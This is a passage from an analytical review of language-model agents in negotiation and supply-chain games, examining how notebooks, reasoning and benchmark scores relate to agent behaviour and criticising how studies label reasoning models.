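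Andric compared three conditions, with 15 runs per model and scenario. In the first, the agents kept no private notes and had reasoning switched off. In the second, they had a private notebook, which they rewrote every turn under five headings: their own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state, an assessment of their opponents, and open issues. In the third, they had built-in reasoning but no notebook.

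| Runs ending in agreement | No notes | Built-in reasoning | Notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 45 | – | 32 of 45 |
| Total | 1 of 180 | 0 of 135 | 141 of 180 |

The same models failed just as completely without reasoning, so reasoning did not cause the lack of agreement, despite the paper's title. Only 1 of the 315 runs without a notebook reached agreement. Unreadable replies, which the program counted as opposition, don't explain the result either. If all of them had been concessions, only 5 of the 135 runs with reasoning would have ended in agreement. When Andric reran DeepSeek's reasoning games with a larger output allowance, 2 of 45 ended in agreement.

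Reasoning did change what happened along the way, at least for DeepSeek. Andric measured the variety of moves in a run as

$$\hat H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 5}\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the share of turns on which agents chose action $a$. A run of nothing but counterproposals scores 0, and one with ten counterproposals and five concessions scores 0.40. DeepSeek with reasoning averaged 0.54 in the electricity scenario, within the range of the notebook runs. Its agents made concessions and traded exceptions, but at the end of every run somebody was still rejecting a core demand, most often the utilities' wish to recover their costs. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counterproposal on every turn of all 45 runs. A researcher who checked only for variety would have noticed the problem with GPT-5.2 and missed it with DeepSeek.

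### Is it the notes or the thinking?

The notebook gives an agent more room to write, a chance to think before acting and a memory of earlier turns. Andric tested these explanations separately.

| Condition | Agreements |
|---|---|
| No notes, but the same output allowance as with the notebook | 0 of 90 |
| Free-form private thinking | 0 of 15 |
| A summary that agents could read but not write | 0 of 15 |
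| Notebooks with other headings | 0 of 60 |
| The original notebook without the word "concession" | 10 of 10 |
| Notebook and built-in reasoning together (DeepSeek) | 12 of 15 |

Producing more output was not enough, and neither was free-form thinking. Notebooks about other matters, such as the process or the form of messages, had no effect, so note-taking in general was not enough either. In the DeepSeek runs with both reasoning and the notebook, reasoning did not prevent agreement.

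Andric concludes that agents have to write down the state of the negotiation themselves. The main evidence is the read-only condition, but a program compiled the summary used there, and it covered only each party's record of softening and the turns remaining, while the agents' own notes also covered open issues and opponents. A fairer test would give one agent's notebook to a second agent that could only read it. The headings might also act as a hint, because an agent that has to list everyone's concessions every turn may assume that concessions are expected, even with the word removed. Most of these tests used only Gemini in a single scenario.

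Whatever the mechanism, a five-line addition to the prompt changed the outcomes far more than reasoning did. In a study that gives notes only to the reasoning model, the effect of the notes could easily look like an effect of reasoning. But notes are not always an advantage. In Hanabi, the reasoning models scored lower with their own notes than with deductions supplied by the game program.

### Too little agreement, then too much

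Even with the notebook, the models do not negotiate realistically. Gemini reached agreement in 43 of 45 runs, nearly always by compromise. Andric judges that neither this one-sided pattern nor a complete lack of agreement matches the record of human negotiation. GPT-5.2 reached agreement in 25 of 45 runs, which looks less extreme, but nobody has run these scenarios with people, so the human rate is unknown.

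In other settings, models agree too readily even without a notebook. The nine models that Liang and Xu tested reached a deal in 98.9% of their negotiations. When models bargain with people, they tend to concede where a person would hold out, according to research cited in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026). The difference may be due to what happens if the parties don't agree. Liang and Xu's buyer and seller earned nothing without a deal and lost money by waiting, whereas Andric's parties could leave the decision to the authority.

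This raises the objection that holding out was the rational choice. If so, the models played well, and the scenario was at fault. Andric replied with agents that follow simple hand-written rules and contain no language model, running each rule 15 times in the first scenario:

| Rule | Agreements |
|---|---|
| Concede more often as the deadline approaches | 14 of 15 |
| The same, with 10% random moves | 13 of 15 |
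| A mixture of the rules other than never conceding | 13 of 15 |
| Support a deal once the others have softened enough | 7 of 15 |
| Concede only after somebody else has | 0 of 15 |
| Never concede | 0 of 15 |

Under the first rule, an agent concedes on turn $t$ of $T$ with probability $(t/T)^\beta$, where $\beta$ varies between agents. With $\beta = 1$ and $T = 15$, the probability is 20% on turn 3 and 80% on turn 12. GPT-5.2 with reasoning behaved like the agents that never concede, and DeepSeek with reasoning behaved like those that wait for another agent to move first.

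The hand-written agents show that agreement was possible and took no great sophistication, but not that it was worthwhile. The agents have goals and red lines but no payoffs, so we cannot calculate whether a party gained or lost by leaving the decision to the authority. An agent that expects the authority to decide on the basis of "positions taken" may have good reason to hold its position until the end. Andric also assumed without testing that the reasoning models were good solvers in these scenarios. The results show that reasoning failed to produce plausible endings, but they do not establish that the models sacrificed realism for better play.

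### Simulated managers

A model that refuses to settle predicts people poorly if they would often settle in the same position, even if its refusal is perfectly rational. Similarly, R1's lower costs in the beer game are a reason to let it order stock, but they are not evidence that it behaves like a human manager. If human teams incur higher costs than R1 teams, that difference makes R1 a worse stand-in for them.

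Reproducing the bullwhip effect, which Jiang and colleagues count as a success, is also a weak test of realism. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave language models the same tasks as the human participants in nine experiments on managerial and customer decisions, including the beer game. The models usually reproduced the effect each experiment had tested, but the spread of their answers often differed from people's. Asking for a chain of thought made the spread more like people's in some experiments and less like it in others. Adjusting how randomly the models picked their words helped more consistently.

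Two other studies had similar results. *Not Yet* (2026) ran a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited resources among several contests, and found that the models' choices followed set patterns more than people's did. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), buyers and sellers bargained over a price, and both sides could accept anything from $225,000 to $235,000. People settled around the midpoint. When the models could exchange only numbers, every model buyer opened at $225,000, including both the reasoning model o4-mini and the non-reasoning models.

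A researcher who wants to simulate managers therefore has to give the model the same information and records that the people had, and compare the whole range of outcomes with human data. Much of the existing work offers little guidance on reasoning models. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, studied ordering biases in GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model, none of which has reasoning training. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao left out reasoning models and switched off optional reasoning so that hidden reasoning would not distort their comparisons. They already have human data for all nine experiments, so repeating their simulations with reasoning on and off, and with and without notes between rounds, would show directly whether reasoning makes a simulated manager more or less like a real one.

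## What scores in mathematics, science and software predict

Someone choosing a model to order stock or negotiate will seldom find a published test of it in that role. Developers mostly publish scores in mathematics, science and software, and Jiang and colleagues cited such scores when they classified their four models. If these scores predicted how a model plays among other agents, researchers would have little need to run the games.

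### Four models on four tests

The DeepSeek scores below come from Guo and colleagues. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports the GPT-5 scores and GPT-4.1's AIME 2025 score. GPT-4.1's other scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*.

| Model | Trained to reason | AIME (year of the contest) | GPQA Diamond | MMLU | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 39.2% (2024) | 59.1% | 88.5% | 42.0% |
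| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 79.8% (2024) | 71.5% | 90.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 48.1% (2024), 46.4% (2025) | 66.3% | 90.2% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5, high effort | yes | 94.6% (2025) | 85.7% | not given | 74.9% |

The reasoning models' lead is widest in mathematics, where R1 scores 41 points above V3 and GPT-5 scores 48 above GPT-4.1. In software the leads are 7 and 20 points, and on MMLU R1 leads V3 by only 2. GPT-4.1 solved more SWE-bench tasks than R1 and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 (41.0%) and o3-mini (49.3%), although o1 and o3-mini scored far higher than GPT-4.1 in mathematics.

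The scores depend partly on how the models were tested. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks because its systems could not run them. Counting those tasks as failures would lower GPT-4.1's score to 52.1% and GPT-5's to about 71.5%. OpenAI also ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, whereas Jiang and colleagues would have used the medium default unless they changed it. GPT-5 pro, which reasons for even longer, scored 88.4% on GPQA, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5*.

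GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 is larger than R1's lead over V3 on all three tests that allow the comparison. In the beer game, however, R1 cut costs relative to V3 by more than GPT-5 did relative to GPT-4.1 when agents saw only their own stage, and the two savings were about equal when agents saw the whole chain. A larger lead on the tests therefore did not bring a larger saving, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a rule.

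All these scores are now out of date. The updated version of *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.2% on AIME 2025, 89.6% on GPQA Diamond and 75.6% on SWE-bench Verified on public leaderboards of 25 March 2026. By then, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI had already said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer useful. Harder tests have replaced it, including FrontierCode 2.0 from the coding company Cognition, which grades a change to a program by whether the project's maintainer would accept it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on it in Anthropic's comparison of November 2026, at 49.1%.

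### What the tests leave out

| Test or game | One fixed answer | All the facts in the prompt | Other agents | Delayed consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | yes, a whole number from 0 to 999 | yes | none | none |
| GPQA and MMLU | yes, one of four options | yes, apart from background knowledge | none | none |
| SWE-bench | no, any repair that passes the tests | no, the model searches the project's files | none | few, because the model can undo its edits |
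| Beer game | no | no | three | yes, after four weeks or more |

A wrong answer to one AIME problem doesn't affect the next, so a model that is right 95% of the time scores 95%. If the same model placed a sensible order in 95% of weeks, it would still place at least one bad order in 64% of 20-week games, and every later week would start from the stock and backlog left by that order.

AIME also requires far more mathematics than the games do. An order-up-to policy needs only subtraction, which V3 and GPT-4.1 can surely do if they solve two fifths to a half of AIME problems. The hard part is noticing that beer already ordered but not yet delivered must be counted, whereas an AIME problem states everything the solver needs.

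The four tests also don't measure what a model tries to achieve. When o1 kept its points in the public goods game, it probably understood the payoffs, and a model with the same aim but more mathematical skill would have kept them too.

SWE-bench comes closest to a game, because the model acts, reads the result and acts again. But it has no other player that predicts what the model will do next and chooses its own actions accordingly.

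### Interactive tasks with one agent

Warrier and colleagues built AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds with unknown rules. A player first explores a world without reward and may restart it any number of times. The player must then fill in a hidden part of the grid, notice when a rule changes, or steer the grid into a target pattern. Warrier and colleagues compared six reasoning models' results on AutumnBench with their scores on public tests.

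| Model | AutumnBench | SWE-bench Verified | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 75.6% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 58.4% | not given | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.6% | 74.6% | 83.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 35.0% | 79.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 53.6% | 84.4% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 15.7% | 30.2% | 77.2% | 91.0% |
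| Rank correlation with AutumnBench | – | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. With $n$ models and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. For SWE-bench the squared differences add up to 4, which gives 0.89. For AIME they add up to 26, which gives 0.26.

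Warrier and colleagues conclude that competition mathematics relies on different abilities from learning how an interactive world works. That may be true, but most of the evidence comes from one model. Qwen ranked second in mathematics and last on AutumnBench, and this gap contributes 16 of the 26 points in the sum of squared rank differences used to calculate the correlation. Without Qwen, the correlation between AutumnBench and AIME scores is 0.70, the same as the correlation with GPQA, which is based on five models. Only the correlation with SWE-bench is statistically significant, and it is based on six models that each attempted every AutumnBench problem once.

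The correlations also differ among AutumnBench's three kinds of task. SWE-bench scores correlate at 0.90 with scores on steering the grid into a pattern, but at only 0.26 with scores on noticing a changed rule. For AIME, the correlations are 0.55 and −0.14. Of the three tasks, noticing a changed rule is the most similar to noticing that a partner has changed strategy, and no model scored above 23% on it. Models often kept to the rules they had worked out while exploring, even when they recognised that new observations contradicted those rules. The human score across all the tasks was 90.2%, based on the 80th-percentile score among the people who tried each problem.

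The link between these scores and performance in puzzle games varies by game. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports that scores in Sokoban correlate with scores in mathematics and coding, and scores in Candy Crush with coding. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Results in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggest where such correlations come from. In that study, a program described the board in text, kept a record of recent moves and prompted the model to reflect on its last move.

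| Player | Sokoban | Tetris | 2048 | Candy Crush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (one run in most games) | 8.0 | 42.0 | 128.0 | 647 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.3 | 14.3 | 105.2 | 447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 105.7 | 182 |
| Random moves | 0.0 | 10.2 | 100.4 | 117 |

With the support program, all nine reasoning models scored above zero in Sokoban and all four non-reasoning models scored zero. Any test that separates the two groups, as AIME does, will therefore correlate with Sokoban scores. In Tetris and 2048, R1 did no better than GPT-4.1, despite its large lead in mathematics. The support program also raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Candy Crush score from 126 to 484, with reasoning on in both cases.

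*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained base models' scores in knowledge, mathematics and coding with the finished models' scores in software repair, command-line work and customer service. The correlations were weak and mostly negative, across up to twelve models depending on which scores were public. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a knowledge test, but differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench, a software repair test.

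A narrow range of scores weakens correlations even when the underlying link is strong. If two tests correlate at $r$ across all models, and the models in a study have only a fraction $u$ of the usual spread on the first test, the correlation to expect in the study is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.7$ and a quarter of the usual spread, $r'$ is only 0.24, and the correlation measured across a dozen models or fewer can then easily be negative. These results therefore show that MMLU no longer distinguishes strong models, not that knowledge is useless to an agent. The finished models had also been trained further, often on agent tasks, and a test of the pretrained base could not reflect that training.

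Qin and colleagues found that scores on their own test correlated much more strongly with SWE-bench scores. Its questions come from records of successful agent work and ask, for example, for the best next step after a given series of steps. Tests seem to predict performance better when their questions are more like the job itself. This is a reason for caution in using these scores to predict performance in games, since none of the tasks compared here involves several agents making their own choices.

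### Tasks with other agents

In the benchmark τ²-bench, the model handles requests from a simulated customer, who may also take actions that change the situation. In the telecom version, GPT-5 succeeded in 96.7% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 34.0%, a wider gap than in mathematics. But o4-mini, a reasoning model that scored 92.7% on AIME 2025, succeeded in 40.5%, slightly less than the 44.0% of GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 40.2% on AIME. Across the seven OpenAI models with both scores, AIME and the telecom test correlate at 0.52, with a 95% interval from −0.38 to 0.92. AIME and GPQA correlate at 0.90 across the same models. The customer and the model also share a goal in these tests, so there is no conflict of interest.

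*LLM CHESS* (2025) tests models in a game with a real opponent, and their chess ratings correlate at 0.69 with their scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The published p-value of 0.089 implies that the comparison covers seven models, and the 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.95. Reasoning models played best, but part of their advantage may come from following the test's rules. Another 35 models scored 0% against an opponent that moved at random, and all their losses came from invalid actions or too many turns of conversation, not from checkmate. Both players in chess also see the whole board, unlike players in the beer game or Hanabi.

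The main evidence for larger groups of agents comes from the imaginary company in which agents lost nothing by sharing information. Yadav and colleagues compared eight models' output in that company with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. They found a correlation of 0.16 ($p = 0.71$) and a rank correlation of 0.08, and concluded that capability does not predict cooperation.

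Eight models cannot support that conclusion. To find the range of correlations compatible with the data, statisticians first convert $r$ to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here $z$ is 0.161 and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.447. The range within 1.96 standard errors of $z$ runs from −0.715 to 1.038, which converts back to correlations from −0.61 to 0.78. The true relation could be strongly positive, fairly strongly negative or absent. A study of eight models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.85 or more. Having the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 models.

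The choice of yardstick matters too, because Chatbot Arena measures what people like to read. SWE-bench scores are available for all eight models, from OpenAI for its own four, from Guo and colleagues for R1, and from the leaderboards for the rest. Comparing them with the models' output in each version of the game gives these correlations:

| Version of the game | Correlation with SWE-bench | 95% interval |
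|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.42 | −0.40 to 0.87 |
| Replies automated | 0.84 | 0.33 to 0.97 |
| Requests automated | −0.05 | −0.73 to 0.68 |

SWE-bench scores predicted output well when a program answered every request, but not at all when output depended on whether agents answered each other. This makes sense, because SWE-bench tests how well an agent works alone.

This rough calculation was made after the results were known and uses SWE-bench scores from different set-ups. Using the leaderboard's lower score for o3 raises the first correlation to 0.54 and hardly changes the others. o3-mini's results showed that the version with automated requests measures more than willingness to share.

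### Why scores rise together

Even a strong correlation between AIME and a game would not show that skill at mathematics wins games. Scores on very different tests tend to rise together, because a developer with more computing power, better data and more experience produces a model that is better at most things. Psychologists know the same pattern from human test scores, and call what the tests have in common a general factor. In its simplest form, the standardised score of model $m$ on test $j$ is

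$$x_{mj} = \lambda_j\, g_m + \varepsilon_{mj}$$

where $g_m$ is the model's general level, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on it, and $\varepsilon_{mj}$ is everything specific to that model and test. If the specific parts are unrelated, tests $j$ and $k$ correlate at $\lambda_j\lambda_k$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9 for a mathematics test and 0.6 for a game. The two then correlate at 0.54, about as strongly as AIME and the telecom test, although nothing specific to mathematics helps anyone play.

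A single underlying ability is probably not enough to explain the differences in models' scores. *lmgame-Bench* breaks its table of scores into several underlying abilities, one of which mainly reflects coding. Qin and colleagues noticed that a few models, such as GLM-4.5, did well on nearly all the agent tasks without leading on general tests, and suggest that these models share a broad "agentic ability".

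The general factor makes it hard to interpret GPT-5's results against GPT-4.1's, since GPT-5 is newer as well as trained to reason. The model o3 helps to separate the two, because it is a reasoning model whose first version dates from the same week in April 2025 as GPT-4.1. OpenAI published scores for all three:

| Test | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 46.4% | 88.9% | 94.6% |
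| GPQA Diamond | 66.3% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| Customer service, retail | 74.0% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| Customer service, telecom | 34.0% | 58.2% | 96.7% |
| Using earlier messages in a conversation | 46.2% | 60.4% | 69.6% |
| Following difficult instructions | 49.1% | 47.4% | 64.0% |
| Finding the right passage in a long text | 57.2% | 55.0% | 95.2% |

In mathematics and science, o3 already had most of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1. It had none of that lead in the last two rows, which measure following instructions and finding the right passage, so OpenAI must have changed something else before GPT-5 came out in August. Both skills help an agent that receives new figures every week and has to reply in a fixed format. GPT-5 could therefore have beaten GPT-4.1 in the beer game partly for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. A beer game with o3 in all four roles would show how much of GPT-5's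 saving an earlier reasoning model could match.

The objection is weaker for R1 and V3. They share a pretrained base and came out within a month of each other, so R1's lower costs probably come more from its training than from general progress.

Changing the training of a single model avoids the problem, because the versions being compared start with the same general ability. In the Hanabi experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, a small model played far better after practice, but its AIME score barely changed, so for that model, at least, skill at mathematics and at the game were largely separate.

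### Does training on checkable answers add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether training like R1's gives a model new abilities or makes it use the ones it has more often. They usually study the question with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

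Suppose a pretrained base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance of solving each problem in half of the set and never solves the others.

| Attempts per problem | Pretrained base | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 5 | 41% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 128 | almost 100% | 50% |

In this invented case, the trained model does far better than the base model when each has one attempt, but far worse when each has many. Training has improved the model on half of the problems and removed its ability to solve the rest.

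Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found a milder version of this pattern in real models. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more mathematics and coding problems than their base models when each had a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them when given many. They concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning paths that its base model could already find.

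One objection is that a model given many attempts can succeed by luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses include the right one about 12% of the time. A base model that produces many bad arguments and one lucky number looks as capable as a model that understands the problem. To deal with this, Zhang, Neubig and Yue counted an attempt as right in the experiments on small models described earlier only if every intermediate step and the final answer matched the correct solution.

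Other replies from 2025 tested reinforcement learning on invented tasks that were rare in pretraining data, and found substantial gains. Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that both sides are right, but about different problems. School mathematics and common programming tasks are so widespread on the web that pretraining already teaches a model most of what it needs for them, while the invented tasks left more to learn. They found the same contrast in their own small models. They recommend training on problems that a model usually fails at the first attempt but solves at least once in many attempts, since problems it never solves provide no reward to learn from. They also recommend updating the selection as the model improves.

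They also tested an extra stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which the model learned to predict text about problems at the edge of its ability. With the same total amount of computation, this stage followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Developers seldom describe such a stage in detail, so some of the apparent effect of reinforcement learning in commercial models may come from it.

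Concentrating a model's existing ability helps a player that gets one attempt a week if the model already tends to place good orders. If its most likely answer is to ignore beer that is already on its way, or to keep all its tokens, the same process could make it repeat that mistake more consistently.

A test could show which of these happened to R1. For each of a few hundred game positions, it would sample 128 orders from V3 and 128 from R1. The positions would come from games in which the other three stages follow a base-stock policy, so that the best order is known. If V3 produces the best order occasionally in nearly every position and R1 produces it often, reasoning training has made R1 more reliable at something V3 could already do. If V3 never produces it in positions where R1 does, the training has probably added an ability that V3 lacked. Orders are small whole numbers, so V3 could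 guess the best one, and the test would also have to check the reasoning.

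## Errors in using benchmarks to sort models into reasoning and base

Researchers also use benchmark scores to decide which models count as reasoning models. Jiang and colleagues do this in Appendix C of their beer-game study to justify calling DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 "deep" and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 "shallow". They put all four models in the right group, but their argument is faulty. Some of its faults recur in other studies and limit what one can conclude from the games.

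### A circular argument

In the appendix, Jiang and colleagues classify R1 and GPT-5 as reasoning models because DeepSeek and OpenAI designed them to reason in many steps, and because both outperform their base counterparts on AIME, GPQA, MMLU and SWE-bench. Teams of R1 or GPT-5 also had lower costs and steadier orders in the beer game, which Jiang and colleagues call "clear behavioral validation" of the distinction.

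The second reason is circular. The study tests how a supply chain performs when its agents reason more deeply, so the agents have to be classified by depth before anyone looks at their costs. If low costs count as evidence that an agent is deep, then the finding that deep agents have low costs is partly true by definition. By the appendix's logic, if the R1 teams had had higher costs than the V3 teams, this would have been evidence that R1 is not a deep model, when it should have been evidence that deep reasoning does not help.

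Jiang and colleagues also apply the criterion selectively. They define a deep thinker as one capable of looking ahead and taking the whole system into account, and some of their game results count against giving R1 and GPT-5 that label. When agents saw only their own stage, a single R1 or GPT-5 agent above the retailer raised the chain's cost. The researchers attributed this to short-sightedness and self-interest instead of questioning the label. In their regressions, R1 and GPT-5 also gave too little weight to beer that had been ordered but not yet delivered, just as V3 and GPT-4.1 did.

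Experimenters often check that a treatment took effect by using a measurement separate from the outcome. In a drug trial, doctors may test patients' blood for the drug before they look at who recovered. The equivalent in the beer game would be to count the tokens each agent wrote before it ordered, but Jiang and colleagues report no such count.

### Why higher scores are not enough

The benchmark scores are at least independent of the game, but one model can outperform another for many reasons, as DeepSeek's earlier models V2.5 and V3 show. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the figures for both.

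| Test | DeepSeek-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | V3's lead over V2.5 | R1's lead over V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.6% | 88.5% | 90.8% | 7.9 | 2.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.3% | 59.1% | 71.5% | 17.8 | 12.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 22.6% | 42.0% | 49.2% | 19.4 | 7.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 39.2% | 79.8% | 22.5 | 40.6 |

V3 beat V2.5 on all four tests, and on three of them its lead was larger than R1's lead over V3. If winning on these tests made a model deep, V3 would be deep compared with V2.5 but shallow compared with R1. GPT-4.1 would also be deep compared with GPT-4o, since OpenAI reports that it outperforms GPT-4o "across the board", including by 21.4 points on SWE-bench Verified.

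A fixed cut-off score would not work, because scores rise gradually and the label has only two values. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the AIME 2024 score of R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experimental model, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It
 passed V3's 39.2% and GPT-4.1's 48.1% along the way. A 50% cut-off would have changed the model's label partway through training, although DeepSeek's method stayed the same. On SWE-bench, any cut-off that classifies R1 as a reasoning model also classifies GPT-4.1 as one.

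How developers train and run a model is a better basis for the label than its benchmark scores. On the developer page *GPT-4.1*, OpenAI calls the model its "smartest non-reasoning model" and says it has no reasoning step. DeepSeek describes R1's training at length. These descriptions are enough to sort the models without scores.

In the appendix, Jiang and colleagues also cite an "architectural distinction" and describe V3 and GPT-4.1 as lacking "intrinsic reasoning modules". This is wrong for the DeepSeek pair. R1 and V3 were both trained from V3-Base, and R1 has no additional module. It differs from V3 in its training. In the main text, Jiang and colleagues present the shared architecture as a strength of the comparison.

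### Counterparts that are not parents

They defend their ranking by pointing out that they compared models within each of two families. In their limitations section, they concede that outsiders cannot see the training data or reinforcement-learning objectives of commercial models, so they "cannot perfectly isolate" strategic reasoning from other effects of training. They still consider the comparisons within each family strong support for the ranking.

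Pairing R1 with V3 is certainly better than pairing it with GPT-4.1. The defence would be stronger still if each deep model had been built from the shallow one it is paired with, because the two would then differ only in what the developer had added, but this is not true of either pair.

In the DeepSeek family, V3 had already learned from the R1 line. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes how:

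1. An internal R1 model wrote answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The answers were accurate but too long and poorly formatted.
2. DeepSeek used them, together with ordinary answers, to train specialist models for each field. A prompt told the specialists to reflect on and check their work, and reinforcement learning then taught them to do so without the prompt.
3. The specialists wrote new answers, and DeepSeek kept the good ones as training examples for V3. The aim was to keep R1's accuracy in shorter replies.

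V3 also went through reinforcement learning with the same algorithm as R1, and a program checked some of its answers in mathematics and coding. The two models therefore differ in how much of this training they received and in the length of the reasoning they learned to produce.

To measure what the specialists' examples contributed, DeepSeek added them to the training of V2.5. V2.5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its answers to those problems became almost twice as long. Its score on the programming test LiveCodeBench rose from 31.1% to 37.4%. V3, which also learned from the specialists' examples, has therefore had a small amount of reasoning training. If such examples also help in the beer game, the gap between R1 and V3 understates R1's advantage over a model with no reasoning training.

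V3 influenced R1 in turn. DeepSeek had V3 compare pairs of answers, four times per pair, and used 66,000 of the pairs to train the reward model that scored R1's answers for helpfulness. So neither model is simply an earlier stage of the other.

The GPT pair is even less closely matched. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* lists which earlier model each part of GPT-5 succeeds:

| Earlier model | GPT-5 model |
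|---|---|
| GPT-4o | gpt-5-main, which answers quickly |
| o3 | gpt-5-thinking, which reasons |
| o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| GPT-4.1 nano | gpt-5-thinking-nano |

GPT-4.1 is not on the list. The reasoning part of GPT-5, gpt-5-thinking, which developers can call directly, succeeds o3, which was already a reasoning model. The list matches models by role and does not show whether they share a pretrained base. For example, the smallest GPT-5 model is a reasoning model, but the one it succeeds was not. OpenAI released gpt-5-main together with gpt-5-thinking, so it would be a closer non-reasoning counterpart than GPT-4.1, but the system card does not list it among the models that developers can call directly.

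Adding a second model family guards against a result specific to DeepSeek, but it doesn't fix a weakness that both pairs share, such as the reasoning model being newer than the base model.

### Reasoning on both sides of the comparison

Jiang and colleagues compared trained reasoning with prompted reasoning, but it is unclear how much reasoning their prompts produced. The messages printed in the appendix contain no instruction to think step by step, only one to put the order at the end of the reply, so the models could reason first. V3 and GPT-4.1 may therefore have reasoned only as much as they usually do, and V3 had learned some of its usual behavior from R1's answers.

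Many newer models can run as either reasoning or non-reasoning models, depending on a setting. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), a version of the five-party negotiation study described earlier, Andric uses GPT-5.2 as a non-reasoning model with effort set to "none" and as a reasoning model with effort set to "high". A published score for such a model is informative only about the setting that produced it.

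If researchers leave the reasoning setting at its default, readers may not be able to tell which kind of model played. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, accessed its models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies. Its table of models describes Grok-4.1-Fast as the "reasoning or non-reasoning variant", whichever OpenRouter's default selected. Several of the models also have names without a date, so the provider can replace the model behind the name, and someone who repeats the experiment a few months later may unknowingly test a different model.

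GPT-5 is similarly ambiguous. In ChatGPT, a router chooses between the fast model and the reasoning model for each question, and its choice can depend on a phrase such as "think hard about this". *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) points out that OpenAI now presents routing and adjustable reasoning as part of the model, which makes it unclear what "model" refers to. If a researcher ran the beer game through ChatGPT, the router could have switched the retailer between the reasoning model and the fast model from one simulated week to the next.

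### When the label itself is wrong

Some studies put a model in the wrong group. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* compares Qwen-3 4B with GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick as "the reasoning models evaluated", but Maverick is an instruction-tuned model with no built-in reasoning stage.

With the mistake corrected, the results show a non-reasoning model doing as well as a reasoning one, since Maverick's chains cost slightly less on average than GPT-5 mini's. The researchers attribute the 70% saving between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini to advanced reasoning, but they also report that Maverick cut costs by 82% compared with the older Llama 3.3 70B, and neither of those is a reasoning model. A newer generation can evidently bring a gain of that size without reasoning training.

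Similar model names can also cause sorting errors. Qwen3-4B can run with or without reasoning, and *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026) tested it both ways. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which learned to play Hanabi in the experiment described earlier, is a non-reasoning model. A results table that lists only "Qwen3 4B" could mean Qwen3-4B with reasoning, Qwen3-4B without reasoning, or Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

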